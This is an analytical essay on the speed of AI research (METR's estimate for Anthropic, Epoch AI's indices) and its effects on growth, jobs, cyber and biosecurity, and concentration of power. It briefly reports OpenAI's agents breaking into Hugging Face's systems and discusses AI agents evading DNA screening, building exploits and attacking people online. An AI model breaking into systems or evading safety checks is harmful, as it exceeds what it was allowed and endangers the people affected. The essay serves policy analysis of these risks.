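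The other common measure is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Calculating it requires estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The index has no natural unit, so whether a rise from 150 to 155 is as large an advance as one from 140 to 145 depends partly on the statistical assumptions. The results also depend on which benchmarks are included. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

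### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

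The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR compared how fast the scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward.

| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
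| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two years at the old pace. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in this estimate, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. According to Brinsa, changing that assumption produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Such estimates are likely to become less reliable, because the best models already solve most of the tasks in many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

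The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. METR says this could be because the original index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, some of the acceleration in the main analysis is not real.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. They also account for most of the difference between METR's 1.9 and Anthropic's earlier figure of about 1.7. However, a jump followed by a smaller acceleration remains possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63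 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well.

This evidence supports the claim that Anthropic's models have improved faster on tasks with gradable answers since late 2025, but it doesn't establish whether they improved 1.4 or 2 times as fast. The difference matters to Anthropic's safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in a document for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

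### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR judged how much of the acceleration each alternative explanation could account for. It did not run an experiment to isolate AI's contribution, such as taking AI away from some of Anthropic's teams. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate of AI's share by then, with the rest due to hiring and other factors.

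Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share of the speedup. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Readers cannot weigh these explanations themselves because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need the estimates of algorithmic progress, for instance, to see whether research had sped up most where people relied most on AI. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR could disclose where a redaction affected a finding, and it acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised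 redactions.

In a public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

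The most serious published challenge to the 80% concerns compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute that trains finished models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

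labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company also multiplies experiment compute by K, progress becomes K times as fast. In the model, 55% of the gain then comes from labour and 45% from compute. Multiplying METR's 80% by the 55% labour share puts AI's share of the total acceleration at 44%.

Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from its records. Tadepalli also assumes that extra compute is easy to obtain, but Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. If Anthropic added less compute than Tadepalli assumes, AI contributed more. Even so, METR's finding about training compute does not rule out Tadepalli's explanation, so the 80% is probably best treated as a high estimate until Anthropic publishes how its experiment compute grew.

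The same issue affects what the doubling implies about individual researchers. Cotra reasons that overall progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms, so for the total to double, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up is due to AI. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour has increased, researchers must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. The easiest ideas also run out faster, so Cotra tentatively estimates that researchers have sped up about 10 times.

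This would mean the 12-fold speed-up in Anthropic's Slack polls is roughly accurate, even though overall progress only doubled. But if Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute for experiments, they would need a much smaller speed-up to produce the same result. Under Cotra's equal weighting of labour and compute, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. The rough match with the polls is therefore weak evidence for either number.

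### Why Epoch AI finds no recent speed-up

Epoch AI's own analysis appears to contradict METR's. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best available model's score had risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier, non-reasoning models. This suggests that progress sped up once, when reasoning models arrived, and has been steady since. The strongest models from the summer were slightly below the trend line. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 161.1 in July, when the trend line was at 163.1. That score is well within the range Epoch AI expects.

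Both findings can be true because Epoch AI tracks the best model from any company, while METR tracked one company. A company that starts behind can accelerate for some time before the industry's best score rises faster. Epoch AI's scores for individual models show this. Anthropic's best model scored 146.9 in September 2025, about three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's best. Anthropic gained 15.6 points in a little over eight months, after taking nineteen months to gain the previous 20. The industry's best score rose by 12.5 points over the same eight months.

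nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, uses this pattern to question the role of AI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Few people credited coding agents for that, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic had a similar break about a year later. It may simply have started using reinforcement learning on a large scale later than OpenAI did, in which case its acceleration would say little about AI doing research.

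METR also thinks that other factors mattered a great deal in late 2025. But it thinks Anthropic's pace stayed high through October 2026 mainly because of AI, though it cannot publish most of its reasons.

Later models should help settle the question. Epoch AI's data include only public models released by mid-August, before GPT-6 Astra, whereas METR also had scores for models in use inside Anthropic. Anthropic could improve quickly without changing the industry trend while it was catching up, but once it leads, it cannot keep gaining points at that rate without making Epoch AI's trend line steeper. If public models continue to gain only about 14 points a year, either Anthropic's faster progress was temporary or it is not releasing its strongest models. A steeper line would confirm that the frontier had sped up, but separating AI's contribution from that of experiment compute would still require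 the companies' internal records.

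## Effects on growth, jobs and incomes

Anthropic's models may be improving about twice as fast as they were a year earlier, but this will not necessarily make the economy grow faster. Faster research has to produce models that are better at paid work, and firms have to adopt those models and reorganise around them before output rises. Wages could then rise or fall, depending on which work people still do.

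### From research to output

The first delay is between better algorithms and useful ability. AI research could speed up through the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, while AI improves slowly at most other work. A model might become far better at optimising code but no better at managing a building site, where good training data is scarce.

Adoption may take longer still. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, some economists noted that electricity, cars and personal computers were in wide use for decades before productivity rose, and others mentioned the years it takes to build power plants and data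 centres. Local opposition can add to these delays. It stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### Why output can grow far less than capability

Even after firms adopt AI, the work it cannot do limits how much they produce. Suppose every unit of output takes one day of analysis and one day of hands-on work. An economy has 100 workers, with 50 doing each kind of work, and they produce 50 units a day. Then AI starts doing all the analysis instantly and for free. If the 50 analysts switch to hands-on work, output doubles to 100 units. After that, a model a thousand times better at analysis would not increase output further. If the analysts cannot switch, output stays at 50 units, even though AI does half the economy's work.

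Economists call tasks complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other. If AI does a share s of the work for free, and everyone who did that work can switch to the remaining tasks, output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its previous level.

| Share of work AI does for free | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
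| 99% | 100 times |

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the slow tasks weak links and argues that growth will accelerate only once machines can do the vast majority of them. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones notes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, and the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

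The example leaves out two things that would make AI's effect larger. First, firms can redesign products to need less of the slow work, whereas the example fixes the proportions. Second, productivity at a task tends to keep rising after machines take it over from people. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that, in data on past US growth, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. After 20 years, a 3-point difference makes productivity at the task about 1.8 times what it would have been if workers had kept doing it.

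### Growth forecasts

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from almost nothing to growth of 30% a year or more, which would double the economy in less than three years. Most of the lower forecasts, which Karger and colleagues review, start from the tasks AI can do now or soon. Daron Acemoglu, for example, judges that most of the tasks currently exposed to AI are of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several of the higher forecasts, including a scenario by Anton Korinek in which machines can replace workers completely. Jones and Tonetti's figures vary a great deal. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) gives their lower figure, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives the higher one.

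| Forecast | Effect on output | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Adds 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth | AI does few valuable tasks reliably |
| OECD | Adds 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years | Country's work is highly exposed to AI |
| Goldman Sachs | Global output eventually 7% higher, over ten years | Firms adopt AI widely |
| Jones and Tonetti, lower figure | Output 4% higher by 2040 | Weak links give way slowly |
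| Jones and Tonetti, fastest scenario | Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 | Computer-like progress across the whole economy |
| Korinek | Growth of 18% a year | Machines can do all work |

These forecasts disagree mainly about how many tasks will stay slow, and for how long. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Growth also depends on whether AI automates research outside software, and whether higher output funds more research, as Davidson and colleagues assume in their simulation. Karger and colleagues cite a rough estimate that, if AI can broadly replace human labour, there is an even chance of growth becoming explosive by 2100.

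The surveyed economists were much more cautious. Their median forecast was 2.5% growth a year, a little above official projections. Karger and colleagues also asked them to imagine rapid progress by 2030, with AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, research projects that take months or days instead of years, and robots that can help in any home or factory. In that case the median economist expected 3.5% growth and gave an 80% chance that it would be between 1% and 7%.

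Growth of 3.5% a year would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' main forecast. In the simple example above, AI could produce a gain of that size by doing only a fifth of all work for free. This seems low given what AI can do in the scenario. It is partly because the main forecast already includes some gains from AI, and because the economists also expected many people to stop working. Still, the 3.5% forecast only makes sense if firms leave much of AI's ability unused for decades, or if the few remaining tasks are very hard to speed up.

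Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run outcomes mainly because they have different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of how fast they expect it to arrive. If so, better measurements of AI research speed, such as METR's, would not resolve most of the dispute about growth.

### Measured effects in 2025 and 2026

In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. If both forecasts are right, and productivity means output per worker, employment at these firms would fall by about 0.6%.

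Economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada put the size of the AI industry in the United States at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the economy, according to Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult*. After adjusting for quality, they estimate that the industry grows by roughly 2,600% a year, almost none of which appears in conventional GDP statistics. The adjusted figure mostly reflects AI getting better and cheaper, so it is weak evidence of how much more other firms can produce with AI.

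Employment data give earlier but conflicting signs. In a study described by Karger and colleagues, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other work. These occupations include software development. Employment of older workers in the same occupations changed little, and wages there rose, so firms may be keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

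Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no stronger at firms that had adopted generative AI. This seriously weakens the claim that AI caused the decline, since one would expect the largest cuts where people use AI the most. Two other studies also suggest limited effects. One found that the overall mix of occupations has stayed broadly stable, and the other that employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged since late 2022 while wages there have not fallen. But these averages cover many occupations, so they could hide larger changes in the hiring and pay of software engineers.

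AI researchers have had more of their work automated than almost anyone else, yet staff numbers at frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. The worked example suggests why. When AI does the coding, the people who choose and interpret experiments become the scarce input, so a company gains more from each one it hires. That stops being true once AI can do those tasks too, which is partly why Chan and colleagues suggest tracking researcher headcount.

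Demand for people who build AI also affects wages elsewhere. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which workers produce AI, so some of the workers AI could replace move into the AI sector when AI becomes more productive. If AI systems build their own successors, there will be fewer of these jobs for displaced workers to move into.

### Selling computing power or using it

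Automated research also gives AI companies a choice between using their chips to serve paying customers and using them to run their own automated researchers, since the same chip cannot do both at once. Sellers of most other machines do not have this choice.

According to OpenAI's own figures, the tenth of its researchers who used the most computing in mid-August each used more than $7,000 worth a day at customer prices, or about $1.75 million over 250 working days. OpenAI gave up that much revenue if it could have sold the capacity, but if the chips would otherwise have been idle, the real cost was little more than electricity.

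A profit-maximising company would move computing power from serving customers to research for as long as it expects the extra research to add more to future profits than customers would pay for that computing power today. Better models raise both amounts, since they do better research and also sell for more. The share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding agents rose 100-fold, but this doesn't show which has risen more, because OpenAI may have taken that capacity from other research instead of from customers.

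If AI companies prioritise research over customers when allocating computing power, customers will face higher prices or tighter usage limits just as the models become more useful. Adoption would slow, and the economic gains would lag behind improvements in capability. But neglecting customers would also weaken the loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which better models bring in revenue, which buys more computing power, which produces better models. For now, investors provide most of the money, so companies can favour research for as long as investors expect it to pay off.

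### Who receives the income

As companies automate research, a larger share of their research budget goes to computing power and a smaller share to people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model in 2024. A company can spend more on research staff even as their share of the budget falls. For example, if it raises annual spending on staff from $1 billion to $2 billion and on computing from $2 billion to $8 billion, the staff's share falls from 33% to 20%.

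The shares of research spending that go to staff and computing are useful evidence because a company that spends efficiently puts money where it adds the most. If staff account for 20% of research spending, 1% more staff should raise total research effort by about 0.2%. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report how they divide their spending among people, computing for experiments and computing that runs automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending on computing for automated researchers. The total computing share alone could mislead as a measure of automation, since companies also buy chips for larger experiments. Experiments already used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, before agents did much of the research.

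Money that would have gone to salaries goes instead to chip makers, data centre owners and power companies. AI companies will not necessarily make large profits. When researchers asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up their chatbots, the answers implied that users gain substantially more than the companies earn. Competition keeps prices low as long as rivals have similar models. If automated research let one company pull well ahead, that company could charge more and keep a larger share of the gains.

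The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of total income. If that share fell from 60% to 30%, output per worker would have to double to keep the average wage from falling. Trammell and Korinek review models in which machines can do essentially all work and find that growth would rise dramatically and labour's share would fall. Wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how scarce natural resources are, and in Korinek's 18% scenario they collapse.

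A shift in income from workers to owners of capital would also reduce tax revenue, because most governments tax work more heavily than capital. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. If workers receive $60 of every $100 of income, the government collects $24. If they receive only $40, it collects $21, and output would have to grow by about 14% to make up the difference. Karger and colleagues cite an argument that the tax system speeds up this shift, because firms can deduct the cost of automation while governments tax the labour it replaces. If an AI company spends a researcher's salary on computing instead, it can still deduct the expense, but the government loses the tax on the salary.

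### Policy responses

The economists in the survey preferred to help workers move to new jobs, and about 72% supported a retraining programme for people who leave jobs at high risk of automation. There is some evidence that such help works. According to research that Karger and colleagues cite, an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to trade shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average and raised participants' total earnings by more than $18,000.

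Retraining looks insufficient if AI progresses rapidly. In that scenario, the economists expected the share of adults working or seeking work to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030, and retraining to recover only one percentage point of that loss. Retraining also works only if there are jobs to retrain for. Chan and colleagues warned in March that rapid progress could displace workers faster than they can adapt.

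Fewer economists supported broader measures. About 37% supported a universal basic income, which they expected to reduce participation in the labour force by two percentage points, and only 14% supported a job guarantee. Among the public, 48% supported a basic income and 57% supported a job guarantee. A tax on computing power would raise money from the input that replaces workers, but 46% of the economists opposed it. One drawback is that it would tax AI that helps nurses as heavily as AI that replaces them.

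*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) proposes influencing which technologies companies develop. Korinek, who is affiliated with Anthropic and the University of Virginia, contrasts self-driving vehicles, which mostly replace drivers, with assistants that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. An early draft of the paper (2020) explains why steering is only a second-best policy. A government that could move money between people at no cost would let companies choose the most productive technology and then share out the gains. Steering becomes attractive when transfers are wasteful or politically difficult.

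Suppose a technology that replaces workers produces $110, of which workers receive $40 and owners $70. A technology that assists workers produces $105, of which workers receive $55 and owners $50. If half of every transfer is lost, raising workers' income to $55 under the replacing technology would cost owners $30 and leave them with $40. Steering towards the assisting technology gives workers the same income and leaves owners $10 better off.

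Now suppose that AI has advanced and workers' labour is worth very little. The replacing technology produces $300, of which workers get $10, and the assisting one produces $200, of which workers get $20. If the replacing technology is used and $20 is taken from the owners, workers still end up with $20 even if half the transfer is lost, and the owners keep $270 instead of $180. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the benefits of steering likewise rise at first as technology devalues labour, then decline, and past some point redistribution becomes the better policy.

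In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek suggests lowering taxes on labour, possibly placing targeted taxes on technologies that purely replace workers, giving workers a say in which technologies their employers adopt, and considering effects on jobs when funding public research. For the period beyond the threshold, he proposes a "seed universal income", a payment to everyone that would start small and rise automatically as non-labour income grows. Public ownership stakes in AI companies could serve the same purpose.

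The most practical objection to steering is that officials would have to know in advance which technologies help workers, and this is hard to predict. The 2020 draft shows that when firms need machines and workers together, making the machines more productive can raise wages more than making the workers more productive. It also shows that if customers would not buy much more of a product at a lower price, any improvement in how it is made reduces the demand for labour. General-purpose models make prediction even harder, because the same coding agent can assist an experienced engineer and remove the reason to hire a new one.

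Korinek wants governments to steer now to gain time to build the institutions that redistribution will need. Faster AI research would shorten that time, and governments might not be able to build them before labour lost most of its value. The economists in the survey gave even their preferred policy, retraining, only a 10% chance of being adopted.

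## Effects on public safety and the balance of power

Faster AI research could also leave governments too little time to protect the public, even if people keep control of AI systems and the systems do exactly what their users want. Attackers could gain dangerous capabilities before anyone has built defences, and a company or state could get so far ahead that nobody else can restrain it.

### Threats that arrive before defences

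Suppose tests show that AI models are 16 months away, at the current pace, from giving amateurs a dangerous ability. A defence against it takes 12 months to build, so it is ready with four months to spare. But if automated research makes AI progress four times as fast, the same gain takes four months, and the defence arrives eight months late.

AI can speed up defensive work too, but it helps less with physical work. The table compares three defences that each take 12 months today. AI speeds up none of the work on the first. On the second, it speeds up the four months of design but not the eight months of manufacturing and distribution that follow. The third is entirely software, so AI speeds up all of it. The table assumes that AI speeds up design and software work as much as it speeds up AI progress, which may be too optimistic.

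| Pace of AI progress | Warning time | No work sped up | Only design sped up | All work sped up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 16 months | 4 months to spare | 4 months to spare | 4 months to spare |
| Twice as fast | 8 months | 4 months late | 2 months late | 2 months to spare |
| Four times as fast | 4 months | 8 months late | 5 months late | 1 month to spare |

The defence that needs manufacturing arrives late once progress is more than 1.5 times as fast as today. Without added delays, the software defence always arrives on time, but its margin shrinks as progress speeds up, so a fixed delay that was harmless at a slower pace can make it late.

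Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that cyber security is entirely digital and may see some of AI's largest and earliest effects. Lohn collected nine arguments from earlier work that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. One reason for both views is that finding flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) suggests that more investment in finding flaws helps attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds the same share of them. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed. If each side finds 10%, the attacker has about 9 usable flaws. If each finds half, the attacker has about 25, but if each finds 99%, the attacker has only about one. Better AI could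 therefore make software less safe for a while before making it much safer.

This assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find, but they are currently slow to do so. According to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), companies took a median of 43 days to install fixes for critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 days in 2024. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies often have to test a fix and shut systems down to install it. Meanwhile, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser. In the table's bottom row, a 43-day delay in installing the software defence would make it late.

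AI agents could remove some of this delay. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes organisations using agents to find and fix flaws in the software they run, without waiting for the vendor. But someone still has to trust an agent to change a hospital's systems while they are in use.

How long defenders have to prepare depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, treats the period before open models catch up with the best closed ones as preparation time for defenders. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch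 AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months as of October. Both estimates are shorter than the 12 months in the example, though they do not show that the gap is still shrinking.

Attackers may also need less skill. In an earlier study by RAND, an American research organisation, AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks. But *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

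Biology is closer to the case in which AI speeds up only the design. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines. Chan and colleagues point out in their September paper that viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines and give them to each recipient. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises a RAND report that finds three more advantages for attackers. An attack costs far less than a defence, attackers can choose one pathogen while defenders must prepare for all of them, and attackers can fail repeatedly and try again. Defenders have more money, better equipment and open access to scientific knowledge, but AI could erode that advantage.

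AI may already be making biological attacks easier. The Institute for Progress reports that current models can design working viral genomes and answer questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures much better than human virologists. A design is still far from an attack, because someone has to do the laboratory work. The cost of sequencing a human genome has also fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks, which is somewhat reassuring, but cheaper sequencing did not give people a virologist's practical advice, as newer models do.

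Some biological defences, such as the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA, are digital and could improve quickly. However, *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) describes research from late 2025 in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs failed to detect them. It adds that no federal framework requires developers to evaluate biological risks before releasing a model. The mismatch seems most serious in biology, while in cyber security it depends mostly on how fast organisations can change their habits.

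### When one side pulls far ahead

Courts, regulators, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain a powerful organisation only if it cannot easily outwit or outpace them. Faster AI research could weaken that restraint even if no one becomes more secretive. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it. At today's pace, the public is six months of progress behind the company. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the same delay would leave the public five years behind, measured at today's pace.

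A company with such a lead could be hard for its own government to control. The Institute for Progress suggests that the company could gain great economic power, or an advantage in areas such as cyber operations and persuasion. Chan and colleagues fear that people with privileged or secret access could use targeted persuasion on key decision-makers. The government would still have police, courts and the power to shut down a data centre, but officials would have to know when to use these powers, and the company might have the only model good enough to help them decide.

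Employees are another check on a company because they can refuse tasks, resign or warn outsiders. More than 1,300 gave such a warning in their July appeal on pacing. If AI systems did the research, a company would need fewer employees, so fewer people could object. Still, the Institute for Progress calls the risk of concentrated power speculative, and the idea that a company could escape government control rests more on plausible reasoning than on evidence.

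AI could concentrate power within a government without being far more capable than it is today. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, argue that AI will, by default, strengthen the US president and federal agencies relative to Congress and the courts. Today a president needs officials to carry out orders, and they may refuse an illegal one because they think it is wrong or fear prosecution under a later administration. AI systems have no such reasons to refuse unless the law requires developers to build them in.

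Officials also reveal abuses, as when leaks and whistleblowers exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. An AI system built to protect government secrets would not go to the press, so officials might give it their most controversial work. AI agents could also act before a court had time to stop them, leaving victims to seek compensation afterwards. If an agent attacked someone online, it might be hard to prove that the government was responsible.

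Congress and the courts could also use AI, but Congress has hundreds of members with competing interests, while the executive can act as one and has many more tasks to give AI. O'Keefe and colleagues do not oppose AI in government, which could make government more efficient and more responsive to voters. Faster AI research would mainly make the problem they describe more urgent by giving the executive more capable agents before Congress had written rules for them.

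Cyber operations are the clearest way for one state to gain a large advantage over another. Cyberattacks have rarely had broad or lasting effects, although governments have long described cyber weapons as strategic. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), they played only a modest role after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, partly because a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that the main limit on such attacks has been a shortage of experts, which AI will relieve. Attackers have also struggled to predict the effects of their operations and to work within complex rules on classified information, and Sulmeyer does not expect AI to help equally with all of these problems.

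A state that expects a rival to pull ahead may want to act first. Suppose it thinks it would get 50% of what is at stake in a dispute today, but only 10% once automated research has strengthened the rival. Acting now would benefit that state if its losses from a conflict were less than 40% of what is at stake. If it expected its share to fall only to 45%, those losses would have to be less than 5%. The rival could promise not to use its lead, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Since the research happens inside companies, a government might also act on a mistaken belief about how far ahead the other side is.

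Chan and colleagues warn that rivals could threaten or take such pre-emptive action. But in the two-state model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, some shifts towards offence make states better off. Their welfare falls at first as offence gets stronger, then rises. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons.

Perhaps no state is that far ahead yet. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China either already has models whose cyber capabilities are similar to those of the most advanced models or will develop them in slightly less than a year. At today's pace of AI progress, a one-year gap gives each side time to respond, but it would matter much more if progress were several times as fast.

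### Earlier cures and stronger defences

Slower research also delays benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring some benefits forward by years or decades, including medical cures and perhaps technologies such as atom-by-atom manufacturing. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, a policy that delayed it by five years would lead to half a million preventable deaths, although nobody could identify the victims.

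AI could also strengthen defences. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects it to detect unusual patterns of disease in human, animal and plant health data, which would give doctors earlier warning of an outbreak. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that biology favours attackers but thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence, according to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1*. Air disinfection is one possibility, since it works against many pathogens, including new ones that nobody has identified yet.

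Cures and defences, like vaccines, often need slow trials, manufacturing and distribution, so some of the harm from an acceleration could come first, even if it eventually does much more good than harm. Restricting dangerous information can help, but it may also slow medicine. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND biosecurity researcher points out that biological data is open because people use it for discovery and saving lives. The researcher suggests giving legitimate scientists access to the datasets easiest to misuse, while still producing the data needed to cure diseases.

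### Reasons to doubt the danger

Slow adoption of new technology may hold back defenders more than attackers, because a criminal group needs no one's approval to use a new tool. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, one critic of open releases observes that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Many sceptics expect society to have more time than these scenarios suggest, because most institutions adopt new technology slowly. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will change in a year, but it is less reassuring about attacks.

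Physical experiments also take time. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because they would still need experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval. These delays make a sudden lead in weapons or manufacturing less likely. But cyberattacks and persuasion need few physical experiments. In biology, an attacker needs to succeed in only one laboratory, whereas defenders may have to protect a whole population.

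AI may also become superhuman at cyber security and mathematics long before it is superhuman at everything else. This gap would give society more time to prepare for general superintelligence. It would not help much against cyberattacks, which require only a narrow ability, but it would reduce the chance that a company or president could use AI to overpower every other institution. Overpowering them would probably take strategy, persuasion and the ability to run large organisations as well as hacking.

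Open models give another reason to doubt that anyone can keep a large lead. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. But this comparison leaves out the stronger models that companies use only internally. And if progress became four times as fast, a four-month lag would amount to 16 months of progress at today's pace.

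The faster open models catch up with the leading models, the harder it is for one company or state to dominate, but the less time defenders have before attackers get the same capabilities. Open models can also help defenders directly. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used an open model to help defend itself. How open the most capable models should be depends partly on whether misuse or concentrated power is the greater danger, which could differ between biology and cyber security.

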